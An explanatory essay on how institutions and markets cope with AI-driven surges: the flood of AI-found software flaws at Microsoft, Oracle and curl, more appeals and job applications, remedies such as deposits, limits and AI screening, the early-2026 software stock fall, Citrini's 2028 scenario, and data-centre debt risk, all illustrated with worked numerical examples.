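Large software companies are fixing far more security flaws than they did a year ago. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*), exceeding its previous record of 1,261 for an entire year. In November it fixed another 1,093, compared with about 100 a month a year earlier, and credited AI with helping to find and fix them (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). Oracle fixed 1,449 in July 2026, up from 309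 in July 2025 (Olivier, 2026, *L'IA débusque deux fois plus de failles de sécurité que l'an dernier*).

These companies control both the search for flaws and the repairs. Microsoft can choose when to search its own code with AI and assign paid engineers to the results, whereas outsiders search a volunteer project's code at whatever pace they like. Faster repair also shifts the backlog to Microsoft's customers, whose security teams must install all the updates. Krebs cites security experts who warn that this is putting extra strain on those teams.

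Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, which is good evidence that most of the backlog can wait. But the danger can grow even if that share stays the same. If the total number of recorded flaws doubles, the number exploited doubles too, from roughly 700 in 2025 to 1,400. Loupia adds that attackers are exploiting flaws sooner.

Deciding which reports can wait is hard when nearly every one is marked urgent. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings critical or high severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

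### Appeals, court cases and job applications

arXiv can turn papers away, but a court or benefits office usually has to decide every valid case. Some of the extra cases would also be justified, because AI helps people who had a good claim but could not write a convincing letter or afford a lawyer.

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 appeals a year, 400 of them justified, and can decide them all. With AI's help, people then submit 2,500, 700 of them justified. If the office can still decide only 1,000 and takes them in random order, it will reach about 280 of the justified ones, so fewer people will get what they are owed than before. A limit of one appeal per person would hardly help if most people had sent only one. The office would need more staff, a quicker procedure for simple cases, or fewer mistakes in its original decisions.

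Employers can fill a job without reading every application. If ten times as many people apply for each job, a recruiter might read the first hundred and ignore the rest, so good candidates who applied late would lose their chance. Recruiters might also rely more on personal recommendations, which would shut out people without contacts. This harm would not show up as a backlog, because employers would delete the unread applications once they filled the job.

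### Limits, fees and AI screening

Most of these surges happen because AI makes submitting something much less work than checking it. Suppose an accepted bug report is worth $1,000 to its sender in reputation, and writing one takes $400 worth of time. Writing one is worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is above 40%. If AI cuts the cost to $10, that threshold falls to 1%.

A deposit could restore some of the sender's caution. If the sender pays $100 and gets it back only if the report is accepted, sending makes sense when

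$1,000 × p > $10 + $100 × (1 − p)

where p is the chance of success. The threshold rises from 1% to 10%. A deposit is fairer than a flat fee because it costs careful senders little, but $100 is a lot of money to a student in a poor country. It could also discourage someone who has found a dangerous flaw and expects nothing in return for reporting it. Removing rewards is a gentler way to change the incentive, but it hasn't been enough for curl, whose disclosure policy offers no payment for reports.

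Limits are simpler to run than deposits, but they treat good and bad work alike. From late October, curl allowed each contributor only two open proposals to change its code. It also began sending vulnerability reports of low and medium severity to a public forum, keeping only the serious ones private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) admits that this does not reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time to exploit minor flaws, but he hopes more people will share the work.

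Institutions could use AI screening to increase their capacity instead of turning people away. Suppose an office receives 1,000 submissions, of which 200 are worthwhile, and its staff can check 400. If they choose at random, they will find about 80 of the worthwhile ones. A screening system that removes 80% of the worthless submissions and wrongly removes 5% of the good ones leaves 350, so staff can check them all and find 190 good ones. Senders might then use AI to rewrite worthless submissions until half of them pass. Staff would then find about 129 good ones, still more than the 80 they would find without screening. In both cases, the system would wrongly reject ten good submissions. An author can post a rejected paper elsewhere, but someone wrongly denied benefits needs a person to reconsider the case, which puts it back in the queue.

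For software, requiring senders to do more of the checking looks more promising. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 Anthropic findings they reviewed. But Anthropic has also sent thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, and when curl assessed 34 reports from Anthropic, it found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. The two results are not fully comparable, because the firms count some real bugs that a project would not consider worth fixing. Cornelißen, who runs a small AI search for flaws, checks each finding before reporting it and includes a reproducible demonstration. Developers have fixed 80% of the search's 120 findings. The sample is tiny and comes from someone promoting the method, but it suggests that sending well-checked reports at a slower rate can lead to more repairs per report.

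Research papers seldom come with the kind of proof that can accompany a bug report, because a reader can't run a program to find out whether an argument is worth publishing. Screening and limits on submissions therefore matter more for arXiv than for curl, which can rely more on proof of the flaw.

### Whether the strain will pass

The surge in reported software flaws could be partly temporary. AI is finding, within a few months, many mistakes that went unnoticed for years, so the pace of discovery should fall once researchers have found the easier ones. This would be a capability overhang closing quickly, and it could leave software safer than before if maintainers and their users get through the backlog.

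Stenberg is less optimistic and expects no decrease for several months. curl's options can be combined in almost unlimited ways, and AI models keep finding sequences that no real user would try. Whenever curl announces a fix, researchers also use AI to look for similar mistakes nearby. The team still managed to publish 24 vulnerabilities with their fixes after a cycle of only six weeks, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*.

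Lasting damage is more likely if experienced people leave. According to the same letter, the maintainers of Mbed TLS, a library for encrypted connections, will stop work on it in April 2027, and curl may drop support for it if nobody takes over. Stenberg does not blame AI reports for their decision, but the case shows how much software depends on a few people who would take years to replace.

Preprints don't draw on a limited stock of old mistakes, so there is less reason to expect submissions to fall on their own. Moderators can adopt AI too, but if they are already behind, matching the growth in submissions won't be enough. If submissions grow by 40% a year and moderators can only ever handle the number that arrived a year earlier, 29% of new papers will exceed their capacity every year. The shortfall will end only if moderators' capacity catches up with submissions or arXiv changes what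 it promises to check.

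## Financial risks of absorption that is too fast or too slow

Investors can lose money on rapid AI adoption before it happens, because share prices depend on the profits investors expect over many years. News of an AI capability can lower a company's share price before the company loses any customers.

Suppose a company will earn $10 million next year, investors expect its profits to grow by 4% a year, and they want a return of 9%. The company is then worth

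$10 million / (0.09 − 0.04) = $200 million

About 79% of that value comes from profits more than five years away. If investors start to think there is a 20% chance that AI will wipe out those later profits, the company's value falls by about 16%, to $168 million, even though the forecast for next year's profits hasn't changed.

If the company owes $150 million, the fall also shrinks the margin protecting its lenders from $50 million to $18 million, and they may refuse to renew the loan. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that changing expectations about adoption could disturb asset prices and funding before the effects reach the wider economy.

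### The fall in software shares

On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins that adapted its workplace assistant, Claude Cowork, to fields such as law and finance. The following Tuesday, shares in the data company Thomson Reuters and the legal-technology firm LegalZoom each fell more than 15%, according to Zahn's *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (2026). The S&P 500 software and services index fell nearly 4% that day and another 0.73% on Wednesday, bringing the loss to about $830 billion, according to Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026). Information Age's *New AI tools tank software stocks* later put the total since 28 January at around $1 trillion.

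Wednesday's fall was the sixth in a row, so the losses began two days before Anthropic released the plug-ins. Investors were already worried that AI agents would reduce demand for business software. AI shares had also done badly that year, according to ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*, so investors may have been retreating from technology generally. But a general retreat doesn't explain why the legal-information companies RELX and Wolters Kluwer had double-digit losses on the same Tuesday. The plug-ins probably caused much of that day's fall, but not the whole trillion-dollar loss.

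The sums provide little evidence about adoption, because customers had barely had time to try the plug-ins. In the example above, a 20% chance of disaster was enough to cause a 16% fall. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* reports that software shares fell sharply again between 20 and 24 February, then recovered slightly when Anthropic announced partnerships with some of the same companies. Investors evidently weren't sure whether Anthropic would replace these firms or supply them.

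### Citrini's chain from layoffs to defaults

A second scare came from *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which the investment research firm CitriniResearch published with Alap Shah on 22 February 2026. It is an imaginary memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. The paper presents this as a scenario, not a prediction.

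The next day, the S&P 500 fell 1.04%. Companies named in the memo fell further, including American Express (7.2%), the delivery company DoorDash (6.6%) and Mastercard (5.8%), according to a LessWrong discussion also titled *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". "Partly" seems right, because the larger losses at those companies suggest that the memo mattered, but investors were already selling software shares over Claude Cowork when it appeared.

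The scenario starts with software. Programmers with AI tools can copy much of a business product in weeks, so customers demand discounts or build their own versions. Customers that lay off 15% of their staff also cancel 15% of their software licences. The software companies respond by cutting their own staff and buying more AI.

AI agents then shop on behalf of consumers. They compare every delivery service, cancel unused subscriptions and avoid card fees of 2% to 3%, which hurts companies that profit from customers' habits. Office workers who lose their jobs take lower-paid jobs, which pushes down wages in those jobs. In one example, a product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up earning $45,000 driving for Uber. Even people who still have jobs spend less because they fear losing them.

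LongPort's *From the "June 2028 Research Report"* summarises a scenario in which loans go bad next. Private-equity firms have borrowed money to buy software companies, assuming that customers would keep renewing. Defaults begin in mid-2027, and a market crash follows in November. Losses spread from private credit (loans made by investment funds instead of banks) to life insurers and the mortgage market. Lenders had considered these mortgages safe because the borrowers had good salaries when they took them out.

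### Demand, prices and policy

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied that the essay ignored macroeconomic fundamentals, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. The most important of these is that money a firm saves on wages goes to somebody else. In one of Citrini's examples, a company cuts its spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Of the $30 million that workers lose, $15 million goes to AI suppliers and the rest goes to the company's owners, or to its customers if it lowers prices.

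Total demand falls only if these recipients spend less of the money than the workers would have. If the workers would have spent $27 million and the recipients spend $18 million, demand falls by $9 million. AI suppliers' spending on new data centres counts too, because it pays builders and electricians.

Citrini describes the cycle of layoffs and weaker spending as having "no natural brake", but such a cycle normally slows down. Suppose that each dollar of lost pay reduces spending by 70 cents after allowing for what the recipients spend, and that firms cut pay by 60 cents for each dollar of lost sales. One dollar of lost pay then causes another 42 cents of losses, then about 18 cents, and so on. The total is

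1 / (1 − 0.42) = $1.72

The losses would grow without limit only if each dollar of lost pay caused at least one more dollar of lost pay. Better AI could keep starting new rounds of layoffs, as Citrini expects, but the damage would then depend on how fast firms adopt the technology.

Lower prices would help consumers. In the scenario, the commission for a home buyer's agent falls from 2.5–3% to under 1%. On a $400,000 house, that leaves at least $6,000 for the buyer or seller to spend on something else. But a general fall in prices and wages hurts people with fixed debts. For someone who earns $6,000 a month, a $2,000 mortgage payment is a third of their income. If pay and prices both fall by 20%, their pay buys as much as before, but the mortgage takes 42% of it.

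Governments could respond to the slump. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion asked why the US Federal Reserve couldn't end it by creating money to buy bonds and giving cash to households. Falling prices would make this easier by reducing concern about inflation. Others replied that the Fed might not act in time even if it could, and that a 95% chance of success still leaves a 5% chance of disaster. A government that relies on taxing wages would also have to tax capital more heavily.

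These replies make a general collapse seem much less likely than the memo implies, but they are less reassuring about particular lenders. Even if total spending holds up, a product manager who now drives for Uber may be unable to pay the mortgage, and a software company that has lost its customers may still default. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, far below the level Citrini describes, but the scenario puts the worst damage in 2027 and 2028.

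### AI builders that need revenue on time

The opposite danger is that customers adopt AI too slowly for the companies that have borrowed to supply it. The Bank of England's July report notes that "technical capability may emerge before revenues are realised", because businesses take time to trust AI. In a capability overhang, lenders have therefore financed capacity that customers are not yet paying for.

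*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg count of the future spending that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had agreed to by late October. The total consists of about $1.3 trillion in leases that have not started, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion in other orders. Alphabet alone accounts for more than $1 trillion. Most of the total isn't yet due, and some of it is for other things, such as content.

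The five companies also borrow directly. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026. That is over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The industry, including chip makers and data-centre operators, is borrowing more than the UK government.

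In December 2025, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey pointed out that AI companies had positive cash flows, unlike many companies in the dotcom boom (BBC, *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*). Less than a year later, Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than they took in. Both are still very profitable, but they now depend more on investors' willingness to lend.

A delay alone can cause a default. For example, a company builds a data centre for $1 billion, using $800 million borrowed at 8% interest and $200 million of its own. It keeps another $100 million in cash. It expects to earn $200 million a year for eight years, after running costs. It eventually earns exactly that much, but its customers arrive three years late.

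| Years | Expected earnings | Actual earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | $200 million a year | None |
| 4 to 8 | $200 million a year | $200 million a year |
| 9 to 11 | None | $200 million a year |
| Total | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion |

Interest costs $64 million a year. The company can pay it in the first year but is $28 million short in the second, so it defaults. On the original schedule, it would have repaid almost the whole loan by the end of year five. Another $92 million in cash would have covered the interest until customers arrived.

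The lenders could wait and add to the loan any interest that the company's cash couldn't cover. Later earnings would then repay them in full during year nine, but if the chips became obsolete after year eight, the company would still owe about $141 million. If the lenders instead sold the data centre for $500 million after the default, they would lose $300 million of the original loan and the buyer would get a bargain. In either case, the technology works and the forecast of total demand was right.

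Real loans have the same weakness. The Bank of England reports that AI debt has tended to run for more than ten years and has mostly paid for buildings and other facilities, which last longer than chips. But a building that can't support the newest chips may also lose value early. Lenders expect to finance many more chips over the next five years, and nobody knows how long those chips will stay useful.

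A large company can cover a delay with profits from advertising or cloud services, but a specialist data-centre operator may have no other income. Faisal (2026) reports in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that bonds of one such operator, CoreWeave, due in 2031, recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar. Someone who bought them at face value and sold at that price would lose about a quarter of their investment, even if CoreWeave never misses a payment.

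### Who would lose, and whether both could happen

Shareholders take the first losses in either case, but the companies are different.

| | Fast absorption | Slow absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Software firms, card companies and other intermediaries | AI developers, chip makers and data-centre operators |
| Lenders | Private credit funds with software loans, insurers that invest in them, and mortgage lenders | Bondholders, banks, and private credit funds with data-centre loans |

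A private credit fund that has lent to both software firms and data centres can't rely on one group doing well when the other does badly, because customers who replace software with AI can save much more than AI companies gain. Suppose a firm replaces a $500,000 software subscription with a program that costs $50,000 a year in AI. The software company loses $500,000 in revenue, but AI suppliers gain only $50,000. Heavy use of AI could therefore bankrupt software companies without bringing in enough money to repay data-centre loans, especially if AI prices keep falling.

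Adoption can also be fast in some industries and slow in most others. Programmers might stop buying certain tools within a year while hospitals and banks take ten years to use the capacity that AI builders have paid for. The most extreme versions of the two risks are less likely to occur together. In Citrini's scenario, AI replaces office workers on a huge scale and chip makers still report record revenue. AI builders would struggle in such an economy only if competition kept their prices very low.

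One crisis could also lead to the other. If defaults on data centres caused a recession, firms that had put off reorganising around AI might do it then, as some American employers did with earlier technology after 2008. New owners who had bought data centres cheaply could charge less for computing, which would make AI more attractive. But a shortage of credit would slow the development of new models and leave many firms unable to pay for reorganising.

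Losses would spread further if the same investors held both kinds of loan or had to sell other assets to repay their own debts. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Such financing is circular when a chip maker invests in an AI company that then buys its chips. One disappointing year could then reduce both the chip maker's sales and the value of its investment. The Bank also found that effects on other markets had been limited so far and that the UK financial system had been resilient.

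In July the Bank tested a severe loss of confidence in AI profits, in which US shares fell 45% over six quarters and companies' borrowing costs rose sharply. UK output fell by 2.2 percentage points, but the damage was within what UK banks had already shown they could survive. This is reassuring about slow absorption, although government bond markets kept working in the test and might not in a real crisis. The test is much less reassuring about fast absorption, because the Bank left the effects of AI on jobs for later work, and in Citrini's scenario those effects make mortgages go bad.
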